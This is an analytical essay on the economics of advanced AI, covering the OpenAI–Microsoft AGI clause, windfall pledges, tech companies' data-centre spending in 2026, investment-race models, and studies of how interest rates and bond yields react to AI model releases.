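Under the October terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended both Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. In April, OpenAI got the exclusive rights ended immediately, without having to prove to a panel that it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft secured the payments until 2030. The payments are reportedly 20% of what OpenAI earns from selling its products. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty".

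The companies renegotiated even though no one had built AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, gives the immediate cause as OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might break their contract. The Decoder also reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, while his company's contract still depended on it.

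The April terms still appear to be in force in late 2026. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports another revision in July, but the main change it describes, the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights, was already in the April agreement.

OpenAI and Microsoft can both check a date, so they no longer need to agree on what AGI is. This removes a serious source of conflict, but if AGI arrives in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to it for several years. The original clause would have prevented this by limiting Microsoft to technology from before AGI and leaving OpenAI, under its nonprofit board, free to decide what to do with AGI itself. The public has lost that safeguard, although only OpenAI could have used it.

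### Pledges made before anyone has won

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a more general promise of this kind. *The Windfall Clause* asks AI companies to pledge now to give away a large share of any extreme profits they make later. The threshold might be, for example, annual profits above 1% of the world's total economic output, which would be roughly $1 trillion today and several times what any company has earned in a year. The share could rise with profits, and a company that never reached the threshold would pay nothing.

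Such a pledge is cheap if a company makes it early. Suppose a company promises half of any annual profit above $1 trillion, and thinks it has a 1% chance of earning $2 trillion in some future year. If it earns that much, it will owe $500 billion, but the expected cost when it signs is only 1% of that, or $5 billion, and any payment is far off. In return, it may get goodwill from governments, the public and the researchers it wants to hire. Once everyone knows which company has won, nobody could persuade it to promise $500 billion for those benefits.

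The company's incentives change after it wins. Escaping the pledge would then save it $500 billion, and it could spend some of that on lawyers, on moving profits into businesses the pledge does not cover, or on lobbying for new laws. This is a commitment problem, because the company will be much stronger by then. A pledge is more likely to bind if it is a contract with a specific beneficiary that has the legal standing and the money to sue.

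The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI stood to benefit from the company's cap on investor profits, but the cap did not last. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was a single-digit multiple of the investment, apparently for new investors. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years and grows about sixfold in ten. In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap and became a public benefit corporation, a business that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its investors can now earn unlimited returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still oversees the company and received a 26% stake.

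That stake was worth about $130 billion, since Microsoft's 27% was worth $135 billion, so the nonprofit's legal claim under the cap had real value. OpenAI had to negotiate with two state attorneys general, who supervise charities, before it could restructure. But the exchange left the nonprofit better off if OpenAI has an ordinary success and worse off if it earns the extreme profits for which OpenAI designed the cap. Suppose OpenAI had owed its investors and staff $500 billion under the cap. If it made $400 billion in total, the nonprofit would have got nothing under the cap but would get $104 billion from its 26% stake. If OpenAI made $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have got $1.5 trillion under the cap but would get only $520 billion from its stake. The nonprofit also has a warrant, a right to further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold, which would narrow the gap.

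No beneficiary could enforce the charter's promise to assist a rival. OpenAI left the promise out of the new principles it published in April 2026, according to Euronews (2026). Altman wrote that month that AGI makes people "do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology widely so that nobody controls it alone. OpenAI can share its technology with the public while still competing, whereas the old promise could have required it to stop competing.

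OpenAI dropped the promise shortly before it might have mattered. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gave a 35–65% chance of such AI before 2028, which is close to the charter's trigger of a better-than-even chance within two years. However, the forecast covers all developers together, and the promise applied only if a rival was ahead. OpenAI would have had to judge whether a competitor, such as Anthropic, was ahead and safety-conscious enough to deserve help.

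## Data centres built ahead of demand

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment (capital expenditure). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that this was 84% more than a year earlier. Most of the money went on chips and data centres, which the companies had to order before they knew how many customers would pay to use them.

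### What the companies are spending

The table compares each company's spending with its free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. The quarterly figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, and the plans for the year come from Fitzgerald. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

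| Company | Capital expenditure, July–September 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | Over 50 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 35 | −2.1 | 135–145 |

The companies report the quarterly figures themselves, and auditors give an opinion only on the annual accounts. The plans are statements of intent, and the companies revise them. Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion between January and July, and Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

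In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies invested $497 billion, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash that their businesses generated, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent over $66 billion in the same months of 2025.

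OpenAI has promised to spend much more relative to its income. Most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from its executives or from leaks. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a venture with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, which intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. That November Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and its annualised revenue at over $20 billion. The commitments averaged about $175 billion a year, almost nine times its revenue at the time.

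Those are the company's own figures, whereas the estimates of its losses come from unnamed sources. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn through $115 billion by the end of 2029. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing power by 2030, which suggests that the $1.4 trillion was never a fixed commitment. Revenue has since grown quickly, and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $100 billion by July 2026. That figure is a projection of revenue from a short recent period over a whole year, so neither company has yet earned its share of it.

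### Why companies order before they know

A data centre's building and grid connection take years to plan and construct, so a company cannot wait for customers before it starts. The building and connection can be used for decades, but the chips lose most of their value within a few years as better ones come onto the market. If a company installs chips before there is enough demand, they will lose value while sitting unused.

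*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a simplified condition for the investment to pay off. Each year's AI revenue must cover the purchase price divided by the equipment's useful life, plus running costs and the return that investors require. Suppose $100 billion of equipment costs $20 billion a year to run, and investors require a 10% annual return. The equipment must then bring in about $47 billion a year if it lasts six years, or about $63 billion a year if it lasts three.

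Companies also commit themselves through leases that do not yet count as capital expenditure. Microsoft's leases on facilities it had not started using rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, and some begin as late as 2031.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described the danger of ordering too much computing power. According to The Decoder (2026), he said that Anthropic's revenue had reached $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. If it kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and he could order $1 trillion of computing power to match. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "no force on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. He also considered fivefold annual growth, which would bring revenue to about $250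 billion.

Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as believing that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" could exist within one or two years. He was less sure how soon it would earn trillions, and said it could take one year, two years or possibly five. A new drug invented by AI, for example, must still go through trials, manufacturing and approval before anyone pays for it. A company that correctly predicts when AGI will arrive could therefore still go bankrupt if revenue comes later than it expected.

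Executives of larger companies have worried more about building too little. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the risk of underinvesting "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Alphabet could use spare equipment elsewhere in its business. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought underinvesting was the greater risk. Both companies had large advertising profits, which Anthropic lacked.

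### What waiting a year is worth

Suppose a company can build a data centre for 100. The site will be worth 160 if demand comes, which has probability p, and 60 if it does not. Building now has an expected profit of

160p + 60(1 − p) − 100 = 100p − 40.

This is positive if p is above 0.40, so a company that could only build now or never should build at any higher probability.

The company could also wait a year to see whether demand comes. If it does, the company builds the site and makes a profit of 55, because missing some early revenue reduces the site's value to 155. If demand does not come, the company builds nothing and loses nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected profit of 55p, so building now is better only if 100p − 40 is greater than 55p, which requires p above 0.89. The threshold is this high because waiting costs the company only 5 if demand comes but saves it 40 if demand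 does not.

A rival makes waiting less profitable, because it can sign up customers in the meantime. If this reduces the value of the late site to 130, waiting earns only 30p.

| Value of a site built a year late | Expected profit from waiting | Build now if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 155, with no rival | 55p | 0.89 |
| 130, with a rival | 30p | 0.57 |
| 100 or less, if the rival takes nearly everything | 0 | 0.40 |

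A company that puts the probability of demand arriving, p, at 0.7 expects to earn 30 by building now. It should wait if it has no rival, because it would then expect to earn 38.5 by waiting, but build if it has one, because waiting would earn only 21. An outsider who sees it build cannot tell whether it has become more confident about demand or more afraid of its competitor.

The example assumes that demand either comes in full or fails, and that the outcome is known after one year. It treats a loss of 40 as no worse than a missed gain of 40, although a loss could bankrupt a small company. It also assumes that the rival's data centre does not reduce the 160 that the first company can earn. If both build now and share the customers, so that each site is worth only 140, building now earns 80p − 40 and the threshold rises from 0.57 to 0.80. Two companies that ignore each other's plans could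 therefore both build when neither should.

The company can also split the project by preparing the site now and buying chips only if demand comes. Suppose the land, power and building cost 30 and could be resold for 20, the chips cost the remaining 70, and the finished data centre would be worth 150 if demand comes, even with a rival. The company would then earn 50 if demand comes and lose 10 if it does not. This is better than waiting if p is above 0.33, and better than building everything at once if p is below 0.75. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, is named after the same strategy.

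### How published models treat rivals

Economists call the ability to invest later a real option, because it resembles a financial option to buy a share at a fixed price. In the standard theory, uncertainty makes waiting more valuable if an investment is hard to reverse. Similarly, in *GATE* (2025), a model of how investment in AI leads to automation, a single planner with no competitor can invest less when it is unsure how much work AI will be able to automate.

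Competition usually reduces the value of waiting, but not always. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) cites work by Helen Weeds in which two rivals both delay because the technology is so uncertain.

Tan's own model concerns the decision to deploy AGI, not to build data centres. The first to deploy takes nearly all the gains, but an unsafe system ruins both sides. Suppose deployment costs 10 and the system has a 50% chance of being safe. A safe system is worth 100 to whoever deployed it, and an unsafe one causes each side a loss of 200. Deploying first has an expected value of 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. Letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −100, so each side would rather deploy, even at an expected loss. Increasing the loss from an unsafe system lowers both values equally, so it does not change the choice.

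The comparison holds only if the rival is certain to deploy, because both sides would do better if both held back. Tan also leaves out the value of waiting for more information, which the data-centre example depends on. Fear of losses cannot deter anyone in Tan's model, but it can deter someone building a data centre, because a data centre without customers hurts its owner far more than its rivals.

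*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, models a case closer to that of data centres. Companies compete for a few dominant positions, and each counts customers won from the others as a gain, although the industry gains nothing when a customer changes supplier. In the simplest textbook contest of this kind, companies divide a prize in proportion to what each spends. Four companies competing for $100 billion would each spend $18.75 billion, so together they would spend three quarters of the prize.

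Rungcharoenkitkul estimates from company accounts and disclosed deals that the AI industry invests about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times if demand responds less to price. Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust* reports that he sees many features of earlier manias in the boom, including those over American canals in the 1830s and British railways in the 1840s. Railways proved useful, so a technology can succeed even if companies overbuild.

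### Present customers, AGI or a bubble

Some of the spending meets existing demand. Google's cloud business more than doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Amazon's grew by 39% to $46 billion, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports 48% growth for Microsoft's Azure. Alphabet is also renting capacity from other cloud companies, although its finance chief expects this to reduce profit margins in the near term. This suggests that its own data centres are in use.

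Amazon and Alphabet spent over $125 billion in the quarter, against about $77 billion of cloud revenue. Some of Amazon's spending was on warehouses, and the equipment will last for several years, so the spending may be sensible if growth continues. At a growth rate of 39% a year, Amazon's cloud revenue would double in about two years, even without AGI.

However, some of the largest customers are AI developers spending their investors' money. Estimates of Amazon's spending in 2027 rely partly on its commitments to provide two gigawatts of capacity to OpenAI and five to Anthropic, using its own chips. Amazon can therefore be filling signed orders for customers who are betting on much more capable AI, and it may lose those orders if the bet fails.

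Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer managers' expectations from their companies' spending. They assume that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would not knowingly invest at a loss, and calculate how much more productive AI must have become for the spending to break even. In 2022 these companies spent $155 billion, enough to maintain a stock of equipment worth $620 billion if a quarter of it wears out each year.

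In the model, a company wants equipment in proportion to its productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of x, the companies enlarge their stock to 620x and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years. Their actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, so

620 × [0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x] = 2,452,

which gives x ≈ 2.7. The first term in the brackets replaces equipment that wore out in the first year. Wachter and Wachter then consider whether further jumps of the same size will occur in 2029 and 2030.

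| Further jumps | Assumed probability | Addition to US GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The larger figures should be treated with caution. The probabilities come from giving each year a 50% chance of a jump, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. The spending up to 2027 supports only the first row, an addition to GDP of less than 1% a year. That is still far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu expected in 2024, when he estimated that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% over ten years. But it is far less than Amodei's country of geniuses would add, which Wachter and Wachter calculate would take about three further jumps.

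Nearly half of the $2,452 billion is an estimate for 2027, a year for which no company had issued formal guidance. The calculation also attributes all the spending to expected productivity, but some of it may come from companies racing each other. If the companies are spending 1.5 times the efficient amount, as Rungcharoenkitkul estimates, expected productivity has to justify only about $1,630 billion, and x falls to about 1.9. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be racing or mistaken, as managers were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Companies that want to protect a monopoly, however, would build less than their expectations justify.

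In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that talk of AGI itself sustains investment. Ordinary hype ends when a product disappoints people, but under what he calls "deep hype", investors can keep believing in AGI through any number of disappointments because the technology is undefined and its arrival date uncertain. OpenAI and Microsoft ran into this vagueness when they tried to write AGI into a contract. However, he studies what industry leaders said and wrote, and does not measure how much investors would have spent without such talk.

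Investors also reacted sharply to ordinary results in October 2026. Alphabet missed its revenue forecast, reported a second quarter of negative free cash flow and lost 13% of its market value. Microsoft still had cash to spare, and its share price hardly moved. Together, the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value. Shareholders would have cared less about one quarter's advertising revenue if they had been content to wait indefinitely for AGI.

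Present demand and competition between cloud companies can explain much of the spending so far, but less of what some companies plan next. SpaceX, which now also builds AI data centres, planned to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. It would be hard to justify tripling the budget in a year based on existing customers.

### Whether AI's customers make money

The boom can last only if the businesses that buy AI eventually profit from it. There is good evidence that AI raises productivity in particular jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Gains for whole companies are harder to find. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries and reported in early 2026 that over 80% of firms had seen no effect from AI on productivity or employment in the previous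 three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

The survey mostly covers a period when AI was much weaker, and businesses often need years to reorganise around a new technology. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), heavy investment before any measurable productivity gain is typical of general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, affect most of the economy. But the early years of a bubble would look the same. Economists remain divided, and in Wells (2026), *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Brynjolfsson speaks only of "creating the potential" for massive productivity gains.

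### Who pays if demand is late

If data centres earn less than expected, shareholders lose money before lenders do. Lenders to a large technology company are fairly safe, because it can still repay them with income from advertising, software or retail. Specialist companies such as CoreWeave, which own data centres and sell their computing power to larger firms, have no such income.

Suppose the owner of the site in the earlier example borrowed 70 of the 100 it cost. If demand fails and the site is worth 60, the owner loses its own 30 and the lenders lose 10. If many owners have to sell at once and the site fetches only 40, the lenders lose 30. AI chips have few other uses, so the likely buyers would be other AI companies, which would probably be short of money too. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that such forced sales make a bust worse, and that losses grow with debt.

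Lenders' exposure is growing. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected firms to rely more on debt, including private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). In January they judged the risks to financial stability moderate. In June the BIS warned in its annual report that disappointing returns could bring "a protracted investment bust", according to Fortune (2026).

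Part of the BIS's concern is circular financing. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and owns part of a growing company, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its customer. According to Quartz (2026), the BIS warns that the terms of such deals are often poorly disclosed and that companies may pledge the same asset to several lenders. A lender may therefore not learn how much its loan depends on one developer until that developer stops paying.

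Taxpayers could also bear some of the loss. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested the federal government might guarantee loans for AI chips. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. But a government might still step in if the losses threatened banks or pension funds. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, treats over-investment in AI as a possible financial crisis that policymakers should prepare for. It counts over 3,000 data centres planned or under construction in the United States.

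If demand came late, some of the investment would still be useful. After the crash of 2000, other companies bought unused fibre-optic cable cheaply and carried internet traffic on it for many years. The buyer of a failed data centre would get a building and a grid connection that could last as long, but if customers came two years late, chips with a four-year life would already have used up half of it.

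## What bond prices and investors' bets say about expected AI

Capital spending depends on what a few technology companies expect, while interest rates depend on the expectations of everyone who saves or borrows, from pension funds to homebuyers. In January 2023 three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term interest rates would be high if savers and borrowers expected transformative AI soon. They noted that rates were low and concluded that either advanced AI was decades away or investors were badly wrong. Economists have since found that bond yields tend to fall when developers release new AI models, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the argument.

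### Why expecting AI should raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) expect the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, to rise if people believe that advanced AI will make them much richer or may kill them. A student who has signed a contract for a well-paid job next year has little reason to save this year. Similarly, if a whole country expects to be much richer in twenty years, people will save less and borrow more, and lenders will be able to charge more. People also have less reason to save if they think they may be dead by then.

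In the standard theory, the real interest rate r is approximately

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²V.

Time preference, ρ, is how much people prefer having something this year to having it next year. The yearly risk of extinction, δ, also makes them prefer having things sooner. Expected growth, g, is the expected yearly increase in what each person consumes. Risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone whose consumption doubles cares half as much about an extra dollar, and if γ is 2, a quarter as much. V is the variance of growth, a measure of how uncertain it is.

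With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, and no extinction risk or uncertainty, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, not far from recent rates in rich countries. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year. Growth of 30% would give a rate of 31%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would add two percentage points to either rate.

The last term lowers the rate, because people who are unsure of the future save in case it turns out badly. With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of two percentage points in yearly growth, it subtracts less than a tenth of a point. If AI raised the standard deviation to 20 points, it would subtract eight points, enough to cancel the effect of four extra points of growth on the rate.

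The rate of 31% assumes that everyone is sure of what is coming. A mere chance of transformation has a much smaller effect. If the real interest rate is zero, savers will pay $1,000 for a bond that pays $1,000 in 30 years. If they then come to believe there is a 50% chance that the money will be worthless to them by then, because they will be dead or too rich to care, they will pay only $500. The bond's yield, which is the annual return from holding it until it pays out, rises from zero to about 2.3%. If the chance is 20%, they will pay $800, and the yield rises to only about 0.7%.

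These figures are upper limits because a payment cannot be worth less than zero. A 20% chance of transformation could add at most about 0.7 percentage points to a 30-year yield, however fast the economy might grow afterward, unless people also changed their expectations of what would happen without it.

### What long-term rates can rule out

The American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, according to Chow and colleagues. Basil Halperin put it at 2.75% in an interview recorded on 31 March 2026 (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). This was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but within the normal historical range. He concludes that investors do not expect with any confidence that growth will reach 30% within the next decade or two. He says growth above 10% would also push rates up a lot, but the effect of growth rising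 to 5% would be hard to detect.

Investors could still think transformation has a substantial chance of happening. By the arithmetic of the bond example, a rise in rates from 1.6% to 2.75% would fit investors raising their estimate of the chance of transformation within 30 years from zero to nearly 30%, but it would fit many other changes equally well. Halperin thinks monetary policy and the fight against inflation are probably why rates have risen since the pandemic. He adds that borrowing for data centres, including a Meta bond of about $27 billion, is probably pushing them up too.

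Slower forces have had even larger effects. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, estimates that changes in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the natural rate of interest (the real rate that neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back) in rich countries by about five percentage points over half a century. Forces this strong could easily mask the effect on interest rates of a 20% chance of transformation, and perhaps of a 50% chance. Long-term rates are therefore good evidence against a widespread, confident expectation of explosive growth, but we can learn little from them about whether investors assign it a smaller probability.

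Investors may also be wrong, and someone who knows better has only a weak incentive to correct them. A person convinced that money will be worthless in ten years gains nothing from a bet that pays out in twelve. That person can spend more now, but world interest rates would move only if tens of millions of people did the same. Professional traders have a stronger motive, because they can profit as soon as other investors change their minds. If the 30-year yield rose from 2% to 4%, a bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose about 44% of its price. Anyone who foresaw this could sell such bonds beforehand and buy them back at the lower price.

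### Evidence that growth and danger affect saving

The argument requires real interest rates to rise with expected growth, but many earlier studies found only a weak or even negative relationship. In the latest version of their paper, from June 2026, Chow and colleagues find that medium-term real rates are higher when people expect faster growth, and that faster growth tends to follow. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that the earlier studies used shorter-term rates, different estimates of expected inflation, or both.

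The 2023 draft estimates the size of the effect, mainly using government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which avoids having to guess what inflation lenders expected. When professional forecasters raised their estimate of growth over the next ten years by one percentage point, the ten-year real rate rose by 0.4 to 1 point, depending on the period and on whether the forecasts were for GDP or consumption. A second set of estimates, using ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts from up to 89 countries, gives a wider range. The average of all these estimates is 0.53. If γ is 0.53, growth of 30% a year would bring a real interest rate of about 17%, which is much less than 31% but still extraordinarily high.

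Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates, so most of the movement comes from factors outside the formula. The draft also showed only a correlation, and its planned test of cause and effect, using announcements of new patents, was unfinished. By December 2024, Chow and colleagues claimed in their abstract that higher growth expectations cause higher rates (reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, 2025).

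Nobody can observe how people save before human extinction, so the evidence on how people respond to danger comes mostly from individuals who learn that they will live longer or die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite research finding that people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which often kills by about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Cold War surveys link fear of nuclear war with lower saving in some cases and higher saving in others.

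People might also want extra money as much as ever after growth makes them richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede a version of this point, citing the economist Philip Trammell, who showed that new products can keep extra money valuable however rich people become. For example, a rich man in 1900 could not buy antibiotics at any price. If people expect AI to offer treatments in 2050 that add decades to their lives, they have a good reason to save for them, so the prospect of growth need not raise interest rates, although the prospect of extinction still would.

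### How a race for wealth or unequal gains would change the result

Households in Maresca's model save partly to spend later, which is the only motive the formula includes, and partly to win a larger share of future AI labour. Owning capital, such as a share in a factory, therefore gives them a claim on future AI labour as well as an ordinary return. A household that lends its money instead gives up that claim, so it wants a higher interest rate. If the capital returns 3% a year and the claim is worth another 9%, nobody will lend for less than about 12%.

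One-year interest rates in the model reach 10–16% when arrival dates are based on published forecasts and AI labour is divided in proportion to wealth, compared with about 3% if households do not compete for shares. American short-term rates have stayed well below 10% since ChatGPT appeared. Few households seem to be saving to own a share of AI labour, either because they do not expect it to arrive or because they doubt that their savings will determine who gets it.

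Maresca later built a model with the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), economic growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as company shares. People who mostly hold safe bonds miss these gains and may see their wages lose value.

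In an economy where shareholders and workers each earn 50, for example, AI might raise shareholders' income to 90 and cut workers' income to 40. Total income grows by 30%, but because workers expect to be poorer, they save more, which lowers the interest rate on safe bonds. In the model, the equity premium, which is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%.

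Blockworks quotes Maresca saying his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". In theory, then, the prospect of transformative AI could raise interest rates enormously or lower them.

### How bond yields moved when AI models came out

In February 2026 Citrini published an essay, written as a memo from June 2028, in which AI replaces so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. Share prices fell at about that time, and some commentators blamed the essay. But other news arrives every day, so it is hard to tell what caused a single fall.

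In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi looked for a pattern in US government bond yields across 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They examined both ordinary Treasuries and TIPS, which protect holders against inflation.

Yields fell around the releases, on average by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. They began to fall ten to fifteen trading days before a release, perhaps because outside experts often try a model early. They were still lower six weeks after the release. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, so the periods around them overlap. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the effects of neighbouring releases, which works properly only if releases have similar effects.

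A release can also be disappointing, so Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus forecasts of when a general AI system will arrive to distinguish good news from bad. The median forecast moved to an earlier date around the time of 17 releases and to a later date around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases where the forecast moved earlier.

They then tested whether chance could explain the pattern. First, they picked random dates 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same, and counted how often these dates produced movements as large as those around the real dates. This assumes that developers release models at random times within a year. A second test kept the real dates but shifted the series of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days, which allows for developers who rush out a model in reply to a rival. This test needs many months of later data, so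 it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025. Finally, they tested whether yields fell most around the releases that brought forecasts forward the most.

The table gives p-values. Each is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI releases had no connection with yields and the test's other assumptions held. All are corrected because Andrews and Farboodi looked at many bonds at once. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

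| Releases and test | 15 trading days before and after | 30 trading days before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All releases, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Earlier forecasts, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Earlier forecasts, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Later forecasts, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Later forecasts, shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |
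| Link between size of forecast change and yield change | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence is fairly strong over the six weeks centred on a release but much weaker over twelve weeks. Andrews and Farboodi prefer the longer period, but only one of the seven results for it is significant. A lasting change in beliefs should still be visible over twelve weeks, although the longer period also includes more unrelated news, which makes any effect harder to detect.

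Andrews and Farboodi tested whether other events could explain the fall in yields. For example, GPT-4 and Claude 1 were released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, and a banking panic can lower yields. When they left out any one, two or three dates, yields still fell around good news, though with some combinations the fall was no longer significant. For long-term bonds, the falls around good news remained significant when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew their random dates from days with other important events, such as central bank meetings and inflation reports.

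### How the interpretation changed

Andrews and Farboodi first circulated their work in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*. In the abstract of a later version from that year, they reported that bond yields fell around AI releases in 2023 and 2024. They wrote that, in a simple model, this meant investors had lowered their expectations of growth, their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome, or both. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" to the question in its title before presenting the abstract.

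By July 2026 they had almost reversed their answer to the question in their title. They now think investors may take transformative AI seriously, because the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI moved when AI news arrived. They keep the simple model as one of several explanations. The two readings are compatible, since investors can take a possibility seriously and still lower their estimate of its probability. But the 2025 reading was strange even then, because it implied that better AI made people expect less from AI. Splitting the results by Metaculus forecasts made this harder to believe, because yields fell most when AI seemed to be progressing faster.

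### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Andrews and Farboodi used the simple model to calculate how much beliefs would have to change. They first looked for signs of greater uncertainty, which should lower rates more at longer maturities because a mistake about long-run growth compounds, but found almost none. At each release, investors would then have had to cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points (if γ is 2) or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome here means extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

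Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to almost three percentage points. For that to be the whole explanation, investors in late 2022 must have put the yearly chance at 3% or more for the period more than ten years ahead. A yearly chance of 3% compounds to about 45% over twenty years, and it is hard to believe that investors who were then lending for 30 years at 1.6% thought the chance was that high.

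If investors fear extinction less, ordinary Treasuries and TIPS should gain in the same proportion, because extinction would make both worthless. Treasuries gained more at long maturities, so investors must have changed their minds about something else too, perhaps inflation. There is no such evidence against the simple model's other explanation, lower expected growth, but it still leaves unexplained why a better AI model would make people expect a poorer future.

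Unequal gains could explain this, as in Maresca's second model. The economist Ricardo Caballero offers a related explanation that does not require anyone to become poorer. Rich households save a larger share of their income, so if they receive most of the gains from AI, they will have more money to lend and interest rates will fall. Both explanations would be more convincing if share prices had risen on the same news, but Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. The gains may have gone to private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or investors may have begun to demand a higher return from shares, which lowers their price.

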